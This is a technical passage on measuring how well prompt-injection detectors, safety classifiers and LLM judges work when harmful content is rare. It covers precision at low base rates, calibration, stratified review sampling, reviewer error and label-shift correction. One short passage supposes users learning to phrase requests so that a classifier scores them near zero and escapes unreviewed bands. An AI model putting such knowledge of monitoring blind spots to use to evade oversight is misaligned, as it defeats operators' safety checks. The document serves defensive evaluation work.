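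A false positive rate measured on one kind of text may not predict the rate on another. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen injection detectors on harmless outputs from agents' tools, and the share they flagged ranged from none to over 90%. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of the tool outputs in one agent benchmark and 67% in another. PIGuard gave the message "Password updated." a score of 1.00. Liu therefore argues for testing detectors on an agent's own tool outputs and reporting recall at a false positive rate of 1%. This is a much better guide than accuracy on a balanced set, but it is still lenient, because if one item in 1,000 is harmful, a detector with a 1% false positive rate can't have a precision above 9.1%, even with perfect recall.

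### Language models as judges

Large general-purpose models used as judges have the same difficulty. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested ten of them on 4,000 answers written by language models. Half of the answers had a planted "hidden intention", such as covert advertising, emotional manipulation or deliberate vagueness. The researchers then calculated how precision would change as such answers became rarer.

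The judges did best when they were told which kind of manipulation to look for. For needless refusals and moralising, GPT-4.1 had a recall of 99% and a precision of 82% on balanced data. Srivastav and colleagues report that precision falls sharply when only 5% of answers are manipulative. Using the formula, it would be 19%.

Judges that had to look for manipulation in general either missed much of it or flagged too many clean answers. OpenAI's o3 flagged only 3% of clean answers but missed 52% of the manipulative ones, while Claude Opus 4 missed 2% and flagged 66% of the clean ones. Some of those flags may have been right, since an answer can contain manipulation that wasn't planted, but Srivastav and colleagues found many that were plainly wrong.

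These are older models, but the researchers also tested the newer GPT-5.4 and concluded that greater capability does not close the gap. GPT-5.4 had a lower average false positive rate than GPT-4.1 (10% versus 19%), but it missed more manipulative answers (27% versus 20%) and had a slightly lower F1 score on balanced data (0.75 versus 0.77). At a base rate of 1%, however, GPT-5.4's precision would be about 7% and GPT-4.1's about 4%. Both are poor, but GPT-5.4 is the better choice for an auditor with too many false alarms, despite its lower F1 score on balanced data.

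The table applies the formula to published error rates, except for the two injection detectors, whose precision at 10%, 1% and 0.1% comes from Shire and Kim. The judges' error rates are averages over the ten kinds of manipulation.

| Detector | Tested by | 50% harmful | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on agent sessions | Abbasi and colleagues | 80% | 31% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
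| Neural network on agent sessions | Abbasi and colleagues | 94% | 63% | 13% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4.1, told what to look for | Srivastav and colleagues | 90% | 49% | 8.2% | 0.9% |
| o3, not told what to look for | Srivastav and colleagues | 94% | 64% | 14% | 1.6% |
| DistilBERT on prompt injections | Shire and Kim | 98% | 81% | 28% | 3.8% |
| DeBERTa on prompt injections | Shire and Kim | 99% | 89% | 43% | 7.0% |

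Every detector in the table has a precision of at least 80% on balanced data, but at a base rate of 0.1%, more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. Precision in deployment could be somewhat higher than the table's figures where a test contains unusually many tricky harmless items, as the agent sessions do.

### Choosing a moderator on balanced data

Balancing a benchmark keeps a model from scoring well by flagging everything or nothing. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) drew about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of seven safety benchmarks and gave every model the same items. Hu reports the false positive rate and the miss rate (one minus recall) separately, so a reader can calculate precision at any base rate.

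Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones. Some of these tendencies depended on the wording of the question. The models chose between option A (flag) and option B (don't flag), and when Hu swapped the letters, OLMo's false positive rate on a set of moral judgments rose from 3% to 73%. Four dedicated guard models flagged between 4% and 19% of harmless items, against an average of 33% for the general-purpose models. But one of them, ShieldGemma, has a policy that covers only four types of harm, and it missed half of the harmful items.

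To compare models for a given deployment, Hu uses the expected cost per item, where λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm:

cost = (1 − b) × false positive rate + b × λ × miss rate

Qwen2.5-32B, which flagged 19% of harmless items and missed 9% of harmful ones, had the lowest weighted error in most conditions. When at most 5% of content was harmful, OLMo had the lowest, unless misses were weighted much more heavily than false positives. As harm becomes rarer, false positives come to make up most of a model's weighted error.

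But the comparison leaves out the option of flagging nothing, which has an expected loss of b × λ per item. With 5% harmful content and misses and false alarms weighted equally, the loss is 0.12 for OLMo and 0.05 for flagging nothing. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the loss is 0.23 for OLMo and 0.20 for Qwen2.5-32B. By the published averages, either Qwen2.5-32B or flagging nothing has a lower loss than OLMo at any base rate and any λ, because OLMo's flags are slightly weaker evidence of harm, with a likelihood ratio of 4.7 compared with 4.9. That margin is small enough for another sample of items to reverse it. More generally, when the base rate is low, a model can have a lower loss than another mostly because it flags little.

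### Calibration error on balanced data

All six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison were overconfident. Fitting one temperature per model, between 2.7 and 9.0, reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any of the models' decisions. But Hu fitted and tested the temperatures on balanced data, so they do not correct for a lower base rate.

Hu also reports ECE separately for harmful and harmless items, before temperature scaling, which is enough to calculate the effect of the base rate. Within each bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy is a weighted average of the gaps for the two classes, so the overall ECE approaches the ECE on harmless items alone as harm becomes rarer. If live harmless items resemble those in the benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B's ECE rises from 37% on the balanced benchmark to 73% at a base rate of 0.1%. Qwen2.5-32B's rises from 13% to 17%, while OLMo's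 falls from 13% to 6%. OLMo's ECE is low because the model tends to answer "don't flag", which is nearly always right when harm is rare.

Published figures for guard models vary just as much from one dataset to another. These percentages come from tests by Lek and colleagues, who averaged ECE over seven datasets. XSTest and OpenAI Moderation mix harmful and harmless prompts, while PHTest contains only harmless ones.

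| Guard model | Average ECE | XSTest | OpenAI Moderation | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8 | 5.3 | 16.0 | 15.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9 | 3.3 | 20.6 | 23.8 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 11.8 | 11.9 | 16.5 | 29.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9 | 10.7 | 8.8 | 13.4 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6 | 10.5 | 16.8 | 30.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7 | 13.3 | 15.5 | 7.0 |
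| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8 | 7.9 | 26.9 | 23.5 |

PHTest has the base rate closest to that of live traffic, and the models rank differently on it than they do by average ECE. Llama Guard 4 has the lowest ECE on PHTest but one of the highest averages. PHTest isn't a sample of live traffic either, because it consists of prompts that only sound dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". The datasets also differ in content and labelling rules, so the base rate explains only part of the variation. The spread was even wider for some older models. Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 9.0% for the original Llama Guard on OpenAI's moderation data and 68.1% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

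### How many clean items a test needs

Showing that a false positive rate is low enough takes many harmless items. If the rate is f, the chance of seeing no false flags among n independent harmless items is (1 − f)^n, or roughly e^(−fn). That chance drops to 5% when fn is about 3. A test with no false flags therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the false positive rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below 0.05%, a developer needs to test about 6,000 harmless items and get no false flags.

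The table combines this rule with the precision formula, assuming 90% recall. For each level of precision, it gives the highest false positive rate that still reaches it and the number of clean items, with no false flags, needed to demonstrate a rate that low.

| Base rate | Limit for half of flags right | Clean items | Limit for nine in ten right | Clean items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 30 | 1.1% | 270 |
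| 1% | 0.9% | 330 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 3,300 | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.009% | 33,000 | 0.001% | 300,000 |

These are minimums because they assume no false flags. A classifier whose true rate of false flags is exactly 0.05% has only a 5% chance of producing none in 6,000 items, and even one with a rate of 0.01% has only a 55% chance. A single false flag raises the number of items needed for the same claim to about 9,500, and two raise it to 12,600.

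Published tests are usually much smaller. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors read the full text of each session and flagged none of the 825 harmless ones, so its apparent precision was 100%. They calculate that its true false positive rate could be as high as 0.4%, which would make its precision about 16% at a base rate of 0.1%. They also found that the detector had mostly learned to recognise the templates behind the synthetic sessions. In Liu's tests, the detector Horizon-Labs flagged none of 339 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, which shows only that its false positive rate is below about 0.9%. On 1,533 outputs from another benchmark, it flagged 0.7%. The two benchmarks differ in content, but chance alone could explain the gap, since a detector with a true rate of 0.7% would flag nothing in a sample of 339 about 9% of the time.

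Uncertainty remains large even when a test produces some false flags. For Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector, the 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from 0.70% to 1.62%. At 99 harmless prompts per injection, that means a precision between 38% and 59%.

The calculation assumes that the items are independent and all harmless. Tool outputs from the same task resemble each other, so 1,533 outputs from 675 tasks carry less information than 1,533 unrelated ones. Liu made sure the items were harmless by replaying the correct tool calls for each task in an environment without any attack. This isn't possible with live traffic. A random sample of 6,000 items at a base rate of 0.1% would contain about six harmful ones, so someone has to check each flag before counting it as false.

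### AUROC and precision-recall summaries

Researchers often want a single number that doesn't depend on one threshold, such as AUROC. AUROC ignores the base rate, which makes it easy to compare between test sets, but it weights all false positive rates equally. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, an operator who wants half of the flags to be right needs a false positive rate below 0.1%, so the other 99.9% of the range is irrelevant to that operator.

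Average precision, a common way to summarise a precision-recall curve, comes closer to what an operator needs. It lowers the threshold step by step and averages the precision, weighting each step by the recall gained. But the result depends on the share of harmful items in the test set, so scores from different test sets are not comparable. Siblini and colleagues (2020) proposed a remedy in *Master Your Metrics with Calibration*, which Abbasi and colleagues adopt. It calculates the precision at every threshold with the formula, for a base rate b that the evaluator chooses:

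average precision at b = sum over thresholds of (recall gained × precision at b)

The logistic regression with an AUROC of 0.879 has a reweighted average precision of 0.523 at a 10% attack rate, 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%. A detector that scores at random has an average precision roughly equal to the base rate, so the result at 2% is more than ten times better than chance. Reweighting uses every attack in the test set at every base rate. In an earlier version of their study, Abbasi and colleagues instead discarded attacks until they made up only 2% of test sessions, which made the confidence interval about 2.5 times as wide.

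Reweighting doesn't settle which detector is better, because the measures disagree. At a 2% attack rate, AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 had a lower reweighted average precision than a simple logistic regression on behaviour alone, 0.089 against 0.152. Its AUROC was higher, at 0.856 against 0.830, and so was its precision at the thresholds meant to catch 80% of attacks, at 8.3% against 5.4%. Average precision depends heavily on the highest-scoring items, so it can favour a detector that finds a few attacks reliably over one that does better at the recall an operator wants. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott et al., 2024) questions the common advice to prefer precision-recall summaries when classes are imbalanced. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting both AUROC and average precision, along with precision at a fixed threshold for several stated base rates.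 Precision at a fixed threshold is the most useful of these for choosing a detector, because it describes the flags that someone would have to review.

Reweighting also can't make up for a small test set. With 825 harmless sessions and a chosen base rate of 0.1%, each harmless session carries slightly more weight than all 831 attacks together. If one harmless session scored higher than every attack, perhaps because of a labelling mistake, precision could not exceed 45% at any threshold. Abbasi and colleagues reported average precision only down to a base rate of 1% because their test set was too small to go lower.

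## Measuring how common harm is in live traffic

Abbasi and colleagues had to assume an attack rate because they had no live traffic to examine. An operator can measure the base rate by having people judge a sample of live traffic and counting the harmful items.

In a simple random sample, every exchange has the same chance of selection, so the share of harmful exchanges in the sample estimates the share in the traffic. The classifier's errors don't affect this estimate. But when harm is rare, a precise estimate requires reviewing many exchanges. If one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten harmful ones. With exactly ten, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Over that range, the precision of a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate varies from 4% to 14%.

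The standard error of the estimate is √(b(1 − b)/n) for a base rate b and n reviewed items, so rarer harm takes more reviews to measure with the same relative precision. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) calculated in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that measuring a base rate of 1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 9,500 labels, and that a base rate of 0.1% takes about 96,000. At a minute per item, 96,000 labels are roughly ten months of full-time work for one person. Methods that estimate the base rate from unreviewed traffic avoid this labeling, but they need assumptions about how the traffic differs from the training data.

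### Sampling by score

A classifier's scores can make each review more informative. Stratified sampling divides the traffic into score bands and draws a random sample from each, with a larger share from the bands where harm is more likely. Each reviewed item then counts for the number of items it represents, which is one divided by its chance of selection (its inverse-probability weight). This is equivalent to a weighted average over the bands:

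base rate = sum over bands of (items in band / all items) × share harmful among those reviewed

Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges in a million are flagged, 80 score just below the threshold and 20 are somewhere in the rest. The operator can afford 10,000 reviews. A typical result would be:

| Score band | Exchanges | Reviewed | Found harmful | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
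| Flagged | 10,890 | 3,000 | 248 | 3.63 | 900 |
| Just below the threshold | 50,000 | 3,000 | 5 | 16.7 | 83 |
| The rest | 939,110 | 4,000 | 0 | 235 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 253 | | 983 |

The estimate is 0.098%, close to the true 0.1%. Its standard error is about 90 exchanges, compared with 316 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would have to be about 12 times larger to be as precise.

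Finding no harm in 4,000 reviews of the lowest band shows only that the band's rate is probably below 0.075%, which still allows about 700 harmful exchanges. The usual variance formula assigns no uncertainty to a band where reviewers found no harm, so it would give an interval that is much too narrow. Lowering the upper limit from 700 to 100 would take about 28,000 reviews of that band with no harm found.

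The method saves fewer labels in practice than in this example. Wei and colleagues tested it on comments from news sites, after a keyword filter had removed some of the toxic ones. Toxic comments made up 4.1% of the remaining comments. Stratifying by a language model's scores reduced the number of labels needed by up to half on this data, and by 15% to 42% on six Reddit forums. The reduction depends on how well the classifier separates the two classes and how the operator divides the reviews among the bands. Wei and colleagues recommend using bands with equal numbers of items and reviewing a small pilot sample from each to find where more reviews would help most.

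Pinterest uses a continuous version of the same idea. Its system, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), selects content with a probability proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score, plus a small constant. In three policy areas, this raised the share of violating items in the sample 6- to 11-fold compared with sampling by views alone. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, it narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Favouring high scores more strongly can make the estimate less precise. When the score was raised to the fourth power, 20% of the sample was violating, but the interval was nearly three times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring items carried very large weights.

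The scores don't have to be calibrated, since they only determine which items people review. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a badly degraded risk score, the estimates remained correct on average, but the interval widened by 63%. Reviewing a sample chosen using a classifier's scores can therefore reveal that the classifier overstates the risk, even if it does so a hundredfold.

### Harm in traffic that nobody reviews

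Weighting can't correct for items that had no chance of selection. Suppose the operator in the example stops reviewing the lowest band to save money. Users then discover how to phrase requests so that the classifier scores them near zero, which adds 1,000 harmful exchanges to that band. The two bands still under review look the same as before, so the operator estimates a base rate of 0.098% and a recall of 92%. The true figures are 0.2% and 45%. If the operator had kept reviewing 4,000 exchanges from the lowest band, it would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one harmful exchange.

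Pinterest's small constant gives every item some chance of selection, but that chance can be very low. In the simulation the constant was one millionth, so an item scored 0.0001 was about 5,000 times less likely to be sampled than one with the same number of views and a score of 0.5. A new kind of abuse with very low scores would be missing from most daily samples and would cause a sudden jump in the estimate when an example appeared. Reserving a fixed number of reviews for low-scoring traffic is safer.

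Many teams review only flagged items, because they have to act on those. They therefore find only the harmful items that the classifier caught, so its recall appears to be 100% however many it misses. Medical researchers call this verification bias. The keyword filter that Wei and colleagues built for their experiment removed 57,000 of 1.7 million comments, and about 33,000 of the removed comments were toxic. Someone who checked only those removed would conclude that 1.9% of all comments were toxic, when the real share was 5.9%. The filter's accuracy was nearly 95% even though its recall was 33%. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of automated moderation, and Wei and colleagues argue that regulators should interpret this as precision and recall.

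Facebook (2021) similarly noted that its proactive rate doesn't show what the company missed. This rate, the share of removed hate speech that the company had found before a user reported it, was over 97%.

Estimating recall requires a sample of what the system let through. In the stratified example, estimated recall is 900 / 983, or 92%, but the sample can't rule out 700 harmful exchanges in the lowest band, which would reduce recall to 53%. Wei and colleagues used 400 reviewed comments per forum to estimate the combined recall of human and automated moderation on Reddit. Moderation had removed at most about 10% of personal attacks on the politics forum and at most 84% on a legal advice forum. These are upper limits because the researchers counted every removed comment as an attack.

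The published intervals are too narrow for so few reviews. Wei and colleagues report that attacks make up 7.0% of visible comments on the politics forum, plus or minus 0.6 percentage points, but their own sample-size calculation implies a margin of about two points. Even with the wider margin, recall on that forum would stay below 14%.

### Reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers have their own recall r and false positive rate f, and the base rate they measure is

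measured rate = r·b + f·(1 − b)

Suppose reviewers recognise every harmful item but wrongly mark 0.5% of harmless ones as harmful. If the true base rate is 0.1%, they would measure about 0.6%, and about five out of six items they marked as harmful would be harmless. Missing harmful items distorts the estimate less. Reviewers who overlook a fifth of them and make no other mistakes would measure 0.08%. A larger sample doesn't correct either error, because it only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong estimate.

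Stratified sampling has the same bias, but concentrates it in a few items. At an error rate of 0.5%, reviewers would wrongly mark about 20 of the 4,000 exchanges from the lowest band as harmful. Each has a weight of 235, so together they would overstate the count of harmful exchanges by 4,700. Asking a specialist to recheck those 20 items would remove most of the error with little extra work.

An operator who knows the reviewers' error rates can also solve the equation for b, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

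b = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

When harm is rare, a small error in the false positive rate, f, causes a large error in the corrected base rate. With perfect recall and a measured rate of 0.6%, an f of 0.5% gives a base rate of 0.1%. If f is actually 0.4%, the base rate is 0.2%, and if f is 0.6%, the base rate is zero. Estimating f precisely enough to measure the base rate to within a fifth would take about 480,000 items already known to be harmless, five times as many as the original random sample needed.

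Reducing reviewer error is usually more practical than correcting for it. Meta's *Precision* (2025), on how the company checks its removals, mentions a process in which two people review an item and a third decides if they disagree. If reviewers made mistakes independently, taking the majority of three would reduce a false positive rate of 0.5% to 0.0075%. But ambiguous items tend to mislead several people in the same way. On test sets labelled by experts, Dobi and colleagues found that a majority of three reviewers had a false positive rate 1.9 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's in one policy area and 1.3 points lower in another. The single reviewer's rate must therefore have been at least 1.9% in the first area and 1.3% in the second, well above the 0.5% in the example, though such test sets probably contain more borderline items than live traffic does.

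Language models have made large samples affordable. Pinterest uses them to label between 10,000 and 100,000 items per policy area each day, at about 5% of the cost of human review. With samples this large, the main constraint is the labeller's false positive rate. Dobi and colleagues write their prompts to keep that rate low, and they estimate it by sending a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. They apply the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the difference between the model's measured rate and the human reviewers' approaches the smallest change the system is meant to detect. Most of the model's false positives are borderline material, so an increase in the measured rate caused by mistakes can still indicate that users are seeing worse content.

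### Published rates

Meta's main measure is prevalence, which Facebook (2019) defined as the share of all content views that are of violating content. The company estimates prevalence by labeling a sample of what people saw. Because the measure is based on views, a violating post that a million people saw counts for more than one that nobody saw.

According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.15–0.16% two quarters earlier. Meta attributes the increase to real-world events. Adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, a drop Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement.

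Some earlier changes in Meta's reported rates came from how it measured them. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the rate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and new review procedures. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gave a similar explanation for a rise in violent content on Facebook. Meta also announced in March 2026 that its next reports would use AI tools to measure prevalence, so the new method could account for part of the latest changes too.

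This makes long-term trends hard to interpret. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* gives a rate of 0.06–0.07% for violent and graphic content on Facebook at the end of 2024, about a third of the latest figure. Since then, Meta has cited more sharing of such content, its efforts to remove fewer posts by mistake, changes in reviewer training and real-world events as reasons for changes in the rate. The published rates don't show how much each contributed.

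YouTube's violative view rate is also a share of views. To estimate it, YouTube has its reviewers check a sample of viewed videos against its rules. It reports a 95% interval, which doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes. The measure leaves out spam and livestreams. YouTube (2021) introduced the measure and reported a rate of 0.16–0.18% for the last quarter of 2020, more than 70% below the same quarter of 2017. The rate also depends on the rules, and stricter rules on online gambling raised it slightly in 2025.

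OpenAI has published rates for signs of a mental health crisis, which are similarly rare, though they are not misuse. It estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Irina Raicu, an internet ethics specialist at Santa Clara University, notes that OpenAI's CEO had recently put weekly users at 800 million, which would make this about 1.2 million people. OpenAI gives no confidence intervals and warns that the estimates may change significantly as its definitions and methods improve. It also says its detection has to tolerate some false positives to find enough real cases, but doesn't say whether it corrected the published rates for them.

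Markov and colleagues found that 3.4% of randomly drawn items were undesired. This is an older point of comparison for harmful use of AI systems more broadly, although undesired content, such as sexual text, is not always an attempt at misuse. Counts of banned accounts or removed posts can't measure how common harmful use is. Wei and colleagues point out that removals can rise with more harm, more moderation or a new policy.

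| Source | What it counts | Rate | Share of | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Facebook | Violent and graphic content | 0.20–0.21% | Views | Q2 2026 |
| Meta, Instagram | Violent and graphic content | 0.14–0.15% | Views | Q2 2026 |
| Meta, Facebook | Adult nudity and sexual activity | 0.07–0.08% | Views | Q2 2026 |
| YouTube | Any violation except spam | 0.16–0.18% | Views | Q4 2020 |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | Weekly users | October 2025 |
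| OpenAI | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | Messages | October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Weekly users | October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | Messages | October 2025 |
| Markov and colleagues | Self-harm | 0.04% | User prompts | 2022 |

### Views, exchanges, accounts and weeks

Most of these rates lie between 0.01% and 0.2%, but the similarity means little because they are shares of different things. Suppose 50,000 people each send a chatbot 20 messages in a week, and 1,000 of the resulting million exchanges are harmful. The rate per exchange is 0.1%. The share of accounts with a harmful exchange is also 0.1% if 50 people are responsible for 20 each, but it is 2% if 1,000 people are responsible for one each.

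The share of accounts with at least one harmful message also depends on the length of the period. If each week a different 1,000 people send one harmful message each, that share reaches 8% after four weeks, while the rate per exchange stays at 0.1%. A rate per view also reflects popularity, since one violating video with a million views counts as much as a million violating videos with one view each.

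Meta and YouTube also measure what is left after moderation. A post that Meta removes before anyone sees it adds nothing to prevalence, even though the classifier had to process it. If the system in the example blocked all 10,890 flagged exchanges, 100 of the remaining 989,110 would be harmful, a rate of 0.01%, compared with 0.1% in the traffic the classifier receives. An operator who used the lower figure to correct the classifier's scores would underestimate the odds of harm by a factor of ten.

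Outsiders cannot calculate Meta's recall from its published figures. The company estimates that about 91% of its enforcement actions on Facebook are correct, but that is a share of pieces of content, while prevalence is a share of views. Calculating recall would require the number of violating posts that stayed up, which can't be derived from prevalence because a few popular posts can produce the same prevalence as many obscure ones.

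The base rate used to correct a score must use the same unit as the classifier. A classifier that scores single messages needs the share of messages that are harmful, and one that scores accounts over a week needs the share of accounts that are harmful in a week. For suicide risk, OpenAI's rate per user is three times its rate per message, partly because the two definitions differ. Using the user rate to correct a message classifier would triple the estimated odds for every message.

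## Correcting scores when the new base rate is unknown

An operator with no reviewed sample of live traffic can try to infer the base rate from the classifier's own output. If only the base rate has changed, recall r and the false positive rate f are still what they were on the developer's test data. The Rogan–Gladen correction for reviewers' mistakes then works for the classifier too, and gives the base rate b from the flag rate:

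b = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of medical tests that come back positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave a formula to correct it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same formula to language models used as judges.

### When the false positive rate is slightly wrong

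Suppose a classifier with 90% recall flags 1.2% of live traffic. If its false positive rate is 1%, the estimated base rate is (1.2 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 0.22%. The estimate rises to 0.34% if the false positive rate is 0.9%, and falls to 0.11% if it is 1.1%. If the false positive rate is above 1.2%, the estimate is negative, which, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes, is meaningless. This sensitivity to the false positive rate is the main difficulty when harm is rare, and it also makes reviewers' mistakes hard to correct for. Recall has a smaller effect. With a 1% false positive rate, lowering recall from 90% to 80% would only raise the estimate to 0.25%.

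The uncertainty has three sources, which *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) separates for antibody surveys: the measurements of recall, of the false positive rate and of the flag rate. With independent samples, the variance is roughly

[var(flag rate) + b²·var(r) + (1 − b)²·var(f)] / (r − f)²

Suppose the developer measured recall on 200 harmful items and the false positive rate on 10,000 harmless ones, and the live traffic consists of a million exchanges. The false positive rate then contributes a standard error of 0.11 percentage points to the corrected estimate, compared with 0.01 from the flag rate and 0.005 from recall. The 95% interval for the base rate runs from about zero to 0.44%. More live traffic would hardly narrow it, but ten times as many harmless test items would cut the margin of error from 0.22 points to 0.07. With only 100 harmless test items, the corrected estimate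 would typically be further from the truth than the raw flag rate.

Dividing by r − f also magnifies every error when the classifier is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied this for models that grade other models' answers. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had an r − f of 0.38 when it graded answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 when it graded answers from Gemma 3. The interval for the second figure included zero, so the correction could have meant dividing by zero. The judge's error rates depended on which model's answers it was grading. In simulations where the judge's quality differed strongly between two models, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates gave a worse comparison than using the raw grades.

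Scaling the flag rate cannot correct the estimate when a classifier flags nothing, because zero times any factor is still zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for transaction agents that caught roughly a fifth of the known failure patterns and raised no flags on one dataset. If the judge's recall per item were known to be 20%, no flags in 10,000 items would still put the base rate below about 0.15%. But the researchers had measured recall per pattern and the flag rate per turn of conversation, so they could not combine the two. They conclude that only human labels can bound the true rate.

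*Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2023) avoids negative estimates by treating the base rate and the error rates as uncertain and calculating which combinations fit the data. This gives a range of plausible base rates, all between 0 and 1. If the classifier can't tell the classes apart, the traffic data don't narrow the range. The range keeps an operator from accepting 0.22% without question, but it doesn't make the estimate more precise.

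### Several kinds of harm

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend the calculation to any number of classes and call it black-box shift estimation. Suppose a model sorts items into harmless content, harassment and threats, and on test data it labels 0.5% of harmless items, 10% of harassment and 60% of threats as threats. In live traffic, then,

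share labelled as threats = 0.5% × share harmless + 10% × share harassment + 60% × share threats

The other two labels give similar equations, and solving all of them together gives the three shares. In matrix form, C is the confusion matrix, whose entries are the shares of test items with each combination of assigned label and true class. The vector μ holds the share of live traffic that receives each label, and w holds the ratio of each class's live share to its share in the test data:

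w = C⁻¹μ

C must be invertible, so no class's pattern of labels can be a mixture of the other classes' patterns. With two classes, this only requires that recall differ from the false positive rate. If the model labelled harassment and threats in the same proportions, the equations would give their combined base rate but not the rate of each. The scores don't have to be calibrated, since the method uses only label counts.

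Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the truth as the labelled and unlabelled samples grow. Their bound on the error is looser when C is close to not being invertible. For a perfect classifier, how close C is depends on the rarest class's share of the test data, so oversampling harmful items tightens the bound. But the bound limits the absolute error in w, and an error that is negligible for a common class can be large relative to a small w. If a class made up half of the test data and 0.1% of live traffic, w is 0.002, and an error of 0.01 would be five times the true value.

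*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a popular variant, Regularized Learning under Label Shifts, which adds a penalty for ratios that differ from one. When data are scarce, the penalty stabilises the estimate by pulling it towards the original class shares. If the test data are balanced but harm is rare in deployment, this pulls the estimated rate of harm towards 50%, away from the true rate.

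Operators can use the same reasoning to detect a change in the base rate without labels. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia detector whose rate of positive predictions rises from 0.1% in August to 5% in January. If pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, only a change in its frequency can explain the rise. An operator can monitor a safety classifier's flag rate in this way, although the rate would also change if the content of harmless traffic changed.

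### Expectation-maximisation

Counting flags treats a score just above the threshold the same as a score of 0.999. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) uses the scores themselves instead. Its method is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for fitting a model when some of the data is missing, in this case the labels of the live items.

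1. Set b to the training base rate.
2. Correct every live score with the closed-form formula, as if b were the live base rate.
3. Replace b with the average of the corrected scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until b stops changing.

For example, a classifier trained at a 50% base rate might give five items scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. In the first pass, the estimated base rate b equals the training rate, so the correction changes nothing and the average score is 27%. That average becomes b in the second pass, so the correction multiplies every item's odds by 0.27 / 0.73, or 0.37. The first item's odds fall from 9 to 3.3, a probability of 77%, and the average falls to 19%. Later passes bring b down to 13%.

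| Score | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.769 | 0.574 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.085 | 0.036 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.039 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.039 | 0.016 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| New b | 27% | 19% | 13% |

The final value is the base rate that makes the live items most probable, given their scores. Saerens and colleagues warned that the procedure might stop at a local optimum. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) later proved that the function the procedure maximises is concave, so any local optimum is also a global one.

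The procedure can converge slowly when harm is rare. Saerens and colleagues needed at most five passes in their main experiment, where the lowest base rate was 10%. In the million exchanges with 1,000 harmful ones, a classifier trained on balanced data with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate might give only two scores, calibrated for the training mix: 0.989 for flagged exchanges and 0.092 for the rest. After five passes the estimated base rate is 0.44%, more than four times the true rate of 0.1%, and it takes over 30 passes to come within 10% of the true rate. An operator should let the procedure run until the estimate settles or use a faster optimiser.

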